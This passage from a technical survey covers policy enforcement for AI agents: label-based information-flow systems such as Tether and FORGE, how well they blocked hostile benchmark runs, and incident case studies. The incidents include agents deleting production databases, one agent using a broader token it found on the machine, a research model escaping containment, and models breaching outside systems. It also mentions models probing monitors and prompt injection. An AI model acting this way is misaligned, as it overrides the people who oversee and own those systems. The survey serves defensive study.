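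Dogwood can respond to sensitive data, but only coarsely. In one of AWS's examples, an agent that has read a patient's chart can't call an outside notification service for the rest of the session. This stops it from sending a diagnosis through that service, but also from announcing that the clinic will close early on Friday. The engine's history shows that the agent read the chart before trying to send the message, but not whether the message contains anything from the chart.

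### Labels on data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and updates the labels as data moves. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, Google and two universities, use four levels of confidentiality:

Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret

The symbol ⊑ means "no more restricted than". A second label, Trusted or Untrusted, records whether the data came from a source an attacker might control. A company's inventory might be labeled (Sensitive, Trusted), and a downloaded web page might be labeled (Public, Untrusted).

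Neither of these pairs is at least as restricted as the other in both respects, so the labels have no single ranking. They form a lattice instead. In a lattice, any two labels have a join, written ⊔, which is the least restrictive label that covers both:

(Sensitive, Trusted) ⊔ (Public, Untrusted) = (Sensitive, Untrusted)

A file that combines the inventory with the web page gets this joined label.

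The agent's context, the text that its model works from, has a label too, known as its taint. Reading a file can raise the taint, and writing to a file can raise that file's label:

- After a read: 𝒯 becomes 𝒯 ⊔ σ(file).
- After a write: σ(file) becomes σ(file) ⊔ 𝒯.

Here 𝒯 is the taint and σ(file) is the file's label. Both rules treat each output as if the whole context influenced it, because nobody can reliably determine which parts did.

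Under these rules, taint never decreases. After an agent reads one salary record, everything it writes is at least as restricted as that record, including an unrelated lunch invitation. Systems therefore need exceptions. Zhou and Zhang describe declassification, which releases restricted data when a policy permits it, and endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision. Whoever writes an exception must get it right, because the lattice no longer protects data once an exception lowers its label.

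### Three commands in Tether

Tether enforces labels on the shell commands of a coding agent. In Sistla and colleagues' example, `servers.csv` contains a company's inventory and `report.txt` contains a harmless status report. The policy lets the agent upload only public files to `api.github.com`. The agent uploads `report.txt`, copies `servers.csv` over it, and tries to upload `report.txt` again.

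| Step | Decision | Label of `servers.csv` | Label of `report.txt` | Taint on the agent's context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Sensitive | Public | Public |
| 1. Upload `report.txt` | Allow | Sensitive | Public | Public |
| 2. Copy `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Allow | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public |
| 3. Upload `report.txt` | Deny | Sensitive | Sensitive | Public |

The two upload commands are identical, so a rule based only on the command would allow both or block both. Tether blocks the second upload because the file's label has changed. The inventory would also keep its label through any number of intermediate copies.

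The context stays Public because copying a file doesn't show its contents to the model. If the agent had displayed the inventory instead, its context would have become Sensitive. A fuller version of the policy would then block the upload of even a public file unless the destination was on an approved list.

To assign these labels, Tether has to find out what each command does, which its text may not reveal. It therefore runs the command on a trial basis:

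1. The command runs in a sandbox with a disposable file layer. It can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. Tether traces the command's system calls and translates them into 11 types of abstract action, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request. Tether checks the actions so far against the policy, and the proxy then forwards or drops the request.
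4. If the policy permits all the command's actions, Tether commits the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The translation is deliberately cautious because a label that is too low could let data out. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if the program wrote something unrelated. This can make a label too high.

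Sistla and colleagues wrote the policy engine in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They proved seven properties of their test policy. One is that Secret data never enters the agent's context during a run that starts without it. The proofs cover sequences of any length, but they start from the abstract actions. If the tracing misses a data transfer, the label stays too low and the proofs can't correct it.

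The team therefore tested the tracing separately. They generated file operations whose correct labels they already knew, and had a model try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The model's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions as the team fixed the gaps it exposed. The test environment was simple, so gaps may remain, but each one the team found had a specific cause in the code that they could fix.

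### What Tether blocked

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks. MonitoringBenchHonest covers system administration, and LinuxArena covers software engineering on simulated production services. In the hostile runs, the agent also pursued a harmful side task.

| Benchmark | Hostile runs blocked | Benign runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
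| LinuxArena | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |

Of the 74 benign runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and 7 contacted undeclared hosts. Sistla and colleagues consider these refusals correct. Tether blocked the other 17, about 1% of all benign runs, mostly because of its cautious tracing. For example, a search across the whole disk opens secret files even if the agent has no use for them, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

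The 100% figure applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. It excludes runs with background processes or database queries, and runs the team couldn't replay from start to finish. Of the other runs that the team could replay, 28.2% from MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% from LinuxArena required a judgment about content. For example, an agent might make a harmful change to code it has permission to edit. All the labels would be correct, so Tether would not block the change.

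A stricter policy could intercept another 36.3% and 71.5% of those runs, respectively, by prohibiting background processes and database connections. It would stop the agent or prompt the user even when the action was harmless. An agent that maintains a web service would probably need both kinds of access, so this policy is closer to a coarse limit than to data tracking.

The test also favored Tether in two ways. The team refined the policy using runs from the same benchmarks, so a new policy for unfamiliar work might make more mistakes. They also selected the runs by what Tether can model, which leaves out judgments about content that a classifier, such as the one in Claude Code's auto mode, can at least attempt. On the same runs, auto mode's classifier caught 91.6% of the hostile runs and blocked 9.7% of the benign ones. When Sistla and colleagues gave it the policy in writing, it caught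 89.2% of the hostile runs and blocked 3.5% of the benign ones, compared with 4.7% for Tether.

The runs were recordings, so they can't show whether a live agent would have found another way to finish its task after a refusal. The prototype is also slow, and it decrypts web traffic only for the simulated services. It would need a decrypting proxy, like those some agent sandboxes use, to inspect encrypted traffic to real websites.

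### Keeping documents out of the plan

Tether assigns one label to the agent's entire context. Zhou and Zhang describe two systems from 2025, CaMeL and Fides, that more closely control how data can influence the agent.

CaMeL separates planning from data processing. For a task such as sending Alice a summary, the plan, based on the user's request, would be to read the approved records, summarize them and send her the result. A separate part of the system processes the records, so a planted sentence in a record could distort the summary but couldn't add a step to the plan. An interpreter carries out the plan and tracks which values each result depends on. Before each tool call, it checks whether the policy allows those values to go to that call's destination.

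This protection depends on the interpreter, the labels on the sources and the rules for releasing data. It also makes some tasks harder to complete. In Progent's example, an email lists the user's tasks, so the system would need a rule for how much the email's text may influence the plan.

Fides keeps the agent's ordinary loop of model and tools, and tracks confidentiality and integrity labels on data as it moves through that loop. It relies on trusted code around each tool to label the results correctly. If that code labels an outsider's email as trusted, later checks will treat the email's contents as trusted.

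Zhou and Zhang point out that untrusted text can cause harm even when the system accepts only a "yes" or "no" from it. If the question is whether a confidential draft has approval for release, that one word decides whether the draft leaves the company. The system therefore has to check whether the source has the authority to answer, as well as limit how much information it can provide.

### Tracing causes in an event graph

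*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, an enforcement system that records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph. An arrow from one event to another means that the first may have influenced the second. Arrows can cross between agents, so if one agent passes a summary to another, the second agent's actions remain linked to the documents used to write the summary.

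Policies for FORGE use Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One rule marks an event as tainted if it is untrusted input, and a second marks it as tainted if it depends on a tainted event. Because the second rule can apply repeatedly, taint follows a chain of any length. Two similar rules track secrets. The policy then uses both results:

Deny(*a*) if ExternalSend(*a*) and Tainted(*a*) and HasSecret(*a*)

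Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document that contains a planted instruction, then reads an internal file, and then tries to email someone outside the company. The email depends on both, so FORGE's rule blocks it. If the agent had read only the vendor's document, the rule would let the email through.

The rule would also allow the email if the agent had read only the internal file, because nothing in the email's history would be tainted. The policy therefore stops a compromised agent, but not one that sends the file outside by mistake. An administrator could drop the taint condition, but then the agent could not send outsiders anything based on internal files, even when its task required it.

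FORGE has to intercept every action and record its dependencies accurately. The policy also has to match what the user wants, including when FORGE translates it from ordinary English. Datalog is predictable because a query on a finite set of facts always ends with one answer. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues report that attacks succeeded about as rarely with FORGE as with information-flow control, but agents completed substantially more tasks with FORGE.

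### Permissions that run out

Agenra (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) is a policy language that combines labels with permissions that an agent uses up. Its main example resembles the earlier mail task, in which the agent should send Alice a summary of a private report. The application requires the text to come from a function that removes the private fields, and the address to come from a designated directory. It also permits only one attempt to send.

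Agenra can therefore enforce limits that a general permission to send mail does not. It looks up the stored text and address itself, so the agent can't submit the private report while describing it as the summary. Identical public text from another source would also fail the check. But Agenra relies on the function that removes the private fields to work correctly, so if that function leaves a salary in the summary, Agenra will still mark the summary as Public.

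A failed attempt uses up the permission, so the agent can't send twice by claiming the first message was lost. But if the mail server did reject the first message, Alice never gets her summary unless someone grants another attempt.

Permissions that run out also make changes to a policy less predictable. In Shivakumar and colleagues' example, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Agenra searches the permissions in order and uses the first that fits. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either object:

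| Permissions, in order | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|
| B once; A once | Both allowed | Second deletion refused |
| A or B once; A once | Deletion of B refused | Both allowed |

Under the wider permissions, deleting A uses up the only permission that also covers B. Widening the permissions breaks a legitimate task and allows a task that the old policy refused. LUN masking avoids this problem because adding a server to one unit's list never uses up another server's access.

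Agenra can check whether a policy change preserves every sequence of calls that the old policy allowed. Of 51 changes that the researchers wrote, it certified all 21 that preserved every sequence and none of the other 30. A change that passes this check can still be unsafe. For example, allowing two messages to Alice instead of one preserves every old sequence but lets the agent send the second message that the original policy was meant to prevent.

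Agenra's proofs assume that calls arrive one at a time. Zhou and Zhang note the same assumption in another system, Bounded Agents, which rejects forbidden combinations of actions. This matters for agents that make calls in parallel, as in AWS's example of three simultaneous transfers. Agenra also relies on a layer of Python code that its proofs don't cover, and that layer can't protect itself from arbitrary Python running in the same process. An agent that writes and runs its own code would need a separate sandbox.

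### The cost of a checker that knows more

The published results measure different things, so they can't rank these systems by how much work an agent still completes:

| System | What it tracks | What has to be right | Effect on the agent's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogwood | Calls and results in one session | Event log, session IDs, choice of events to count | Failed requests can use up a limit; AWS's guides give no task results |
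| Tether | Labels on files and on the agent's context | Kernel, tracing, file layer, proxy, initial labels | Blocked 4.7% of benign recorded runs |
| CaMeL | The sources of each value | Interpreter, source labels, release rules | Harder to plan tasks whose steps come from a document |
| Fides | Confidentiality and integrity through the agent's loop | Code that labels tool results | Labels can block a step the task needs |
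| FORGE | Influences between events | Interception, dependency records, policy | Kept more ability to complete AgentDojo tasks than information-flow control |
| Agenra | Labels, sources and remaining permissions | Python layer, tool descriptions, functions that lower labels | A failed attempt can prevent a legitimate retry |

The array applies the six-cell mask for Host A and Host B without using any history, so it will handle the same request the same way tomorrow. Each of these systems loses some of that simplicity, which Anderson wanted in a reference monitor.

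InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because an administrator who adds temporal conditions gives up Cedar's automated analysis. Decisions can also take longer as the event log grows. The log needs trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, durable storage and separation between customers, and it may contain sensitive data that needs protection.

OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, is adopting Cedar partly because Cedar policies can be compared automatically and partly because Cedar offers a path to temporal policies later (Raman, 2026, *Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell*). Tether and Agenra show that proofs about sequences of actions are possible, but their proofs apply to a model of the agent's actions. Much of the risk then moves to the code that connects that model to real files and tools.

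A company that only wants to cap its refunds may just need a separate account with a limited balance, like the one for paying suppliers. The payment service already tracks that balance, which reflects every earlier refund, whichever agent, session or gateway it came from. But an account balance can't show that `report.txt` now contains the company's inventory. A rule about that file needs a system like Tether, and the company then has to trust Tether's tracing code as well as the policy.

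## What incidents show about controls outside the agent

Researchers have tested most of these controls on simulated services or recorded runs. Real incidents involve the permissions that companies actually set up, although the public accounts are incomplete and several come from companies defending their own products. Four questions help to find what failed in each case:

1. Was the action outside the grant?
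2. Did the request pass through an enforcement point?
3. Did that enforcement point work correctly?
4. Could the agent or an attacker change its rules?

Here "the grant" means all the authority the agent could use, including any credentials it happened to find. An instruction to leave production data alone doesn't reduce that authority, because nothing outside the agent enforces the instruction.

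The repair depends on the answer. If the grant allowed the action, a more reliable enforcement point would have allowed it too, so the owner needs to narrow the grant. If the request bypassed every enforcement point, the owner has to close that route. If an enforcement point was faulty, the owner has to fix it and preferably add another limit behind it. If an attacker could edit the rules, the owner has to put those rules under separate control.

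| Incident | Outside the grant? | Passed an enforcement point? | Did it work correctly? | Could the agent or attacker change its rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025: an agent deleted a customer's production database | No | None separated development from production | Not applicable | No sign of it |
| PocketOS, 2026: an agent deleted a company's production database | No, a token it found allowed this | Yes, the hosting company's check on tokens | Yes | No sign of it |
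| AWS, December 2025: a 13-hour outage linked to a coding agent | No, its role allowed this | Yes, AWS's access controls | Yes, but with the wrong settings | No sign of it |
| CoreBreak, August 2026: users could run tools without the model | Yes | Yes, the harness | No, but an outer limit held | No sign of it |
| Binance, October 2026: thieves used an internal AI tool | Not public | Yes, the service that signs transfers | Not public | Apparently |
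| OpenAI, September 2026: a research model reached the internet | Yes | Yes, the limits around its training environment | No | No sign of it |

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 the agent deleted a database of executive contacts belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor in software companies. According to a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days, and both his app and its database were on Replit. The Stack quotes Lemkin's complaint that the deletion happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software.

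Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that an agent in development had deleted production data, and said this was "unacceptable and should never be possible" (Fortune, 2025). Fortune reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually after the agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, but Fast Company credits Replit with the recovery. According to a description quoted by The Stack, the rollback feature covers database changes, so the agent was probably wrong about that too. After such an incident, users should check the service's own backups before relying on the agent's account of the damage.

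The code freeze was only an instruction. A separate production database, with a credential the agent didn't have, would have stopped the deletion, just as the array keeps Host A out of unit C. Lemkin could still have built and tested the app on a development copy. He would have needed another step to move finished changes into production, but no changes should have gone there during a freeze.

Replit afterwards began separating the two databases automatically. Masad also announced a "planning-only" mode, in which users can discuss a project with the agent without risking the live code. That mode is an enforcement point only if Replit's software withholds the tools that make changes. If the software just tells the model not to use them, the mode has the same weakness as the freeze.

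### PocketOS and the token on the disk

PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database and its backups with a single request to Railway, which hosted both.

A press article in the AI Incident Database quotes Crane as saying the deletion took nine seconds. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it hit a credential problem. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, then found an unrelated token that had authority over everything in Railway's programming interface (API).

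*Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab) gives Railway's account. The API received a valid token and carried out the request, as it would have for any script. The token covered the customer's whole account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or one environment within a project, but Abdelwahab concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. Railway says the deletion made the backups look unavailable in its dashboard. It also keeps copies at another site in case of disasters, and it recovered the database.

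If the token had been limited to the staging environment, Railway would have refused to delete the production volume. The agent could still have finished its task, even if that meant deleting a volume in staging. The limited token would probably have served its original purpose too, since Abdelwahab says the actual token had more access than the work required.

Giving the agent a narrow token for its own task would not have been enough. When a credential didn't work, the agent looked for another way to proceed and found a broader token on the same machine. Refusing one request can therefore lead an agent to try again with a different credential. The limit has to cover every credential the agent can read, or a sandbox has to hide any it doesn't cover. A gateway might not have helped either, because the agent sent its request directly to Railway.

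Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but the API, which the agent used, deleted volumes immediately. A delay that applies only in the dashboard is like a LUN mask in a server's own adapter, because a request sent another way avoids it. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API and now also delays the deletion of backups.

With that change, an agent holding the same token could still request the deletion, but PocketOS would have two days to reverse it. Abdelwahab concludes that the issue "can't happen moving forward". That may be true of deleted volumes, but an agent with the database password could still empty the tables with ordinary commands, and recovering the data would require a backup from before the commands ran.

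### The AWS outage and the misconfigured role

The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter and describes a 13-hour interruption to one AWS system in mid-December 2025. Engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make certain changes, and Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

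Amazon responded that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a named set of permissions). It said the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers had inquired about it. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* also reports Amazon's statement that AI tools were involved only by coincidence.

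The two sides also disagree about how often this has happened. The Decoder quotes a senior AWS employee who knew of at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the newspaper's claim of a second event affecting AWS is entirely false.

The accounts of the December outage are easier to reconcile, because an agent can choose a bad repair and a misconfigured role can let it proceed. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But an engineer who is allowed to delete a production environment may almost never consider doing so to fix a fault, while an agent might consider it much sooner. Abdelwahab makes a similar observation about Railway's users, that an agent's actions match its instructions less closely than a person's do. Permissions that worked for years with careful engineers may therefore be too broad for an agent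 that inherits them.

A role that let Kiro change the environment but not delete it would have stopped this action. It is less certain whether Kiro could still have done the job, because neither side explains the original fault. Kiro could have made a smaller repair if one would have worked. If the environment did need rebuilding, the agent could have prepared a plan for an engineer with a separate role to carry out.

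In PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, an Amazon spokesperson also says that Kiro requests authorization by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. But the engineer who delegated the job may be the one who answers the request, and may already be inclined to let Kiro continue. According to a commentary in the AI Incident Database, a person making such a change would typically have needed another engineer's approval, but Kiro's changes didn't trigger that requirement.

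Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to production systems. This would work best if the reviewer had to approve the deletion itself. A reviewer who only approves access for a repair might not realize that the agent could use that access to delete the environment.

### CoreBreak and the limit behind the harness

In the three deletions, the agent used authority it already had. CoreBreak, made public in August 2026, was a set of faults in the software that was supposed to control how tools ran. It affected agent runtimes (the software that runs the loop of model and tools) from AWS, Google and Vercel. These runtimes could run tools that no model had requested.

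The flaw in AWS's harness let a logged-in user bypass the model, so any safeguard that depended on the model's judgment had no effect. For example, a developer might have relied on the model to read a customer's complaint before deciding on a refund.

According to AWS, the flaw exposed only the tools that the customer had configured on that harness, so the outer limit still held. On a harness whose only tool looked up orders, the worst result would have been unauthorized lookups. Nothing in the bulletin indicates that users could add tools to the list.

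The protection this gave depended on which tools were on the list. If the list included a refund tool, the user could have run it, and the list didn't limit the amount. A gateway in front of the refund service could still have refused a request above $500, and the payment service's own limits would still have applied. A customer who had assumed that the harness might fail was therefore much better off than one who had given it every available tool.

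AWS fixed the flaw on its own servers by 31 July 2026, four days before publishing its bulletin, and customers didn't have to install anything. This is an advantage of a centrally run harness, but central operation had also exposed many customers to the same mistake. The bulletin credits two researchers for reporting the flaw and doesn't mention any attacks that used it.

### Binance's internal AI tool

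On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. One step in the theft involved an AI tool that belonged to Binance. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Reuters' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026) give this sequence from the company's incident report:

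1. In June, an engineer on the team responsible for wallets downloaded a tool that the attackers had tampered with. Binance found the infection, replaced the computer and reset the engineer's credentials. By then the attackers had learned who else worked on the wallets.
2. In September, another engineer went through interviews for a fictitious job and downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
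3. On 20 October, the attackers used the compromised computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems.
4. Nine days later, they used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the wallet-signing service, which authorizes transfers.

The published accounts don't explain what permissions the AI tool had or how the attackers used it. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Binance, uğradığı siber saldırıya dair ilk bulgularını açıkladı* (2026), Binance described its findings as preliminary and withheld some technical details so that other attackers couldn't use them. An independent review is to follow. It is too early to say whether the tool was given too much access or a fault let it exceed its permissions. The attackers might also have reached the developers' systems without the tool.

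If the tool needed authority over other employees' computers, it should have had the same protection as a management server in a storage network. Adapted to this case, the test for storage in NIST's draft guidelines is whether someone who took over one engineer's laptop could then easily compromise the most important systems. Giving the tool separate, limited access for each team would have made that harder while still letting employees use it for their own work.

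The last enforcement point was the signing service. In its *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, Binance said it had found no evidence that any private keys had leaked. The attackers didn't need to copy the keys if they could get the service to sign transfers for them.

An hourly cap on the amount the service would sign could have reduced the loss. The cap would have to allow customers' ordinary withdrawals, while larger transfers could wait for approval on a system that no developer's credentials could reach. Developers could still have written and tested wallet software without being able to authorize real transfers. Neither Constantin nor Reuters describes the limits the service already applied.

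Whether the attackers could change the rules may matter most here. Reuters reports that they used 50 signing transactions to manipulate the account, and that Binance had to develop new procedures to revoke authorizations. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop all the transfers. This suggests that the attackers had changed who was allowed to move the funds and could do so without using the normal withdrawal route. The first 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP left in four minutes, but the final unauthorized transfer came nearly four hours after the attack began.

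About $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen or intercepted by 3 November, less than half the total. *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (Cabral, 2026) reports that Binance also rebuilt systems and revoked the affected engineers' credentials. Binance had taken similar steps after the infection in June, but the attackers still knew what they had learned about the wallet team before the credentials were replaced.

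### OpenAI's containment pause

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model that was supposed to be inside a restricted training environment gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in the restrictions and reports that the mechanism for stopping the model also failed. Both controls were outside the model.

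As background to the pause, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorization. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

OpenAI's models also got past controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests, which the company describes in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, but nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. A model's restraint can't make up for a faulty boundary in such a test, because part of the purpose is to find out what the model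 can do without that restraint.

OpenAI described its new arrangements in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI can also stop the output of a research job within 35 seconds of an order.

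Removing internet access is the most important of these changes, because it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so a stop that took 35 would have come too late. The 35 seconds also don't include the time it takes to notice the problem and order the stop. A fast stop is still useful against a longer series of actions, such as the transfers from Binance that continued for almost four hours.

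A model working offline can't practice on live websites or download a package that nobody supplied in advance. OpenAI can provide copies of the material it expects a model to need, but many deployed agents can't work offline because their job is to use outside services.

OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment. They may find gaps that human testers would miss, and each discovery gives engineers a specific fault to fix. But as Anderson warned about penetration exercises, a failed attempt to break out doesn't prove that the containment has no gaps.

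The company has also changed who decides whether work may continue. A model now needs a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments like those in aviation and nuclear power, although OpenAI describes that standard as aspirational. Having to write such a document could make a team explain why it expects a boundary to hold before relying on it, but would not strengthen a faulty boundary.

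### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

A single incident can show that a route exists, but not how often controls fail. That would require the following figure:

failure rate = harmful attempts that succeeded ÷ all harmful attempts

Public incidents include only some of the cases in which a control worked. When a gateway refuses a forbidden refund, it usually just logs the refusal, and the company has little reason to publish it. Six known failures therefore don't establish a failure rate, because they could come from a hundred attempts or from ten million.

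Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected threats linked to North Korea in 2026, and it is unusual in giving such a number. A failure rate can't be calculated from the one theft and these 57 threats, because the threats may have met quite different defenses and the count excludes attempts that nobody detected.

The known cases are also not a random sample. The Replit and PocketOS deletions became widely known after angry customers wrote about them. The AWS outage reached the press through people familiar with it, and Amazon says no customer had asked about the interruption. Users soon notice when an agent destroys their database, but they might never find out if it copied a customer list, so published incidents probably overrepresent deletions and outages.

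Experiments can count blocked and successful attempts, as Sistla and colleagues did with Tether, but the figures apply only to the attacks and tasks the researchers chose. Operators could add evidence from real use by publishing how many requests their gateways and services refuse. Someone would still have to sort those refusals, because a blocked $600 refund might be an attack, an agent's mistake or a legitimate request that the rule should have allowed.
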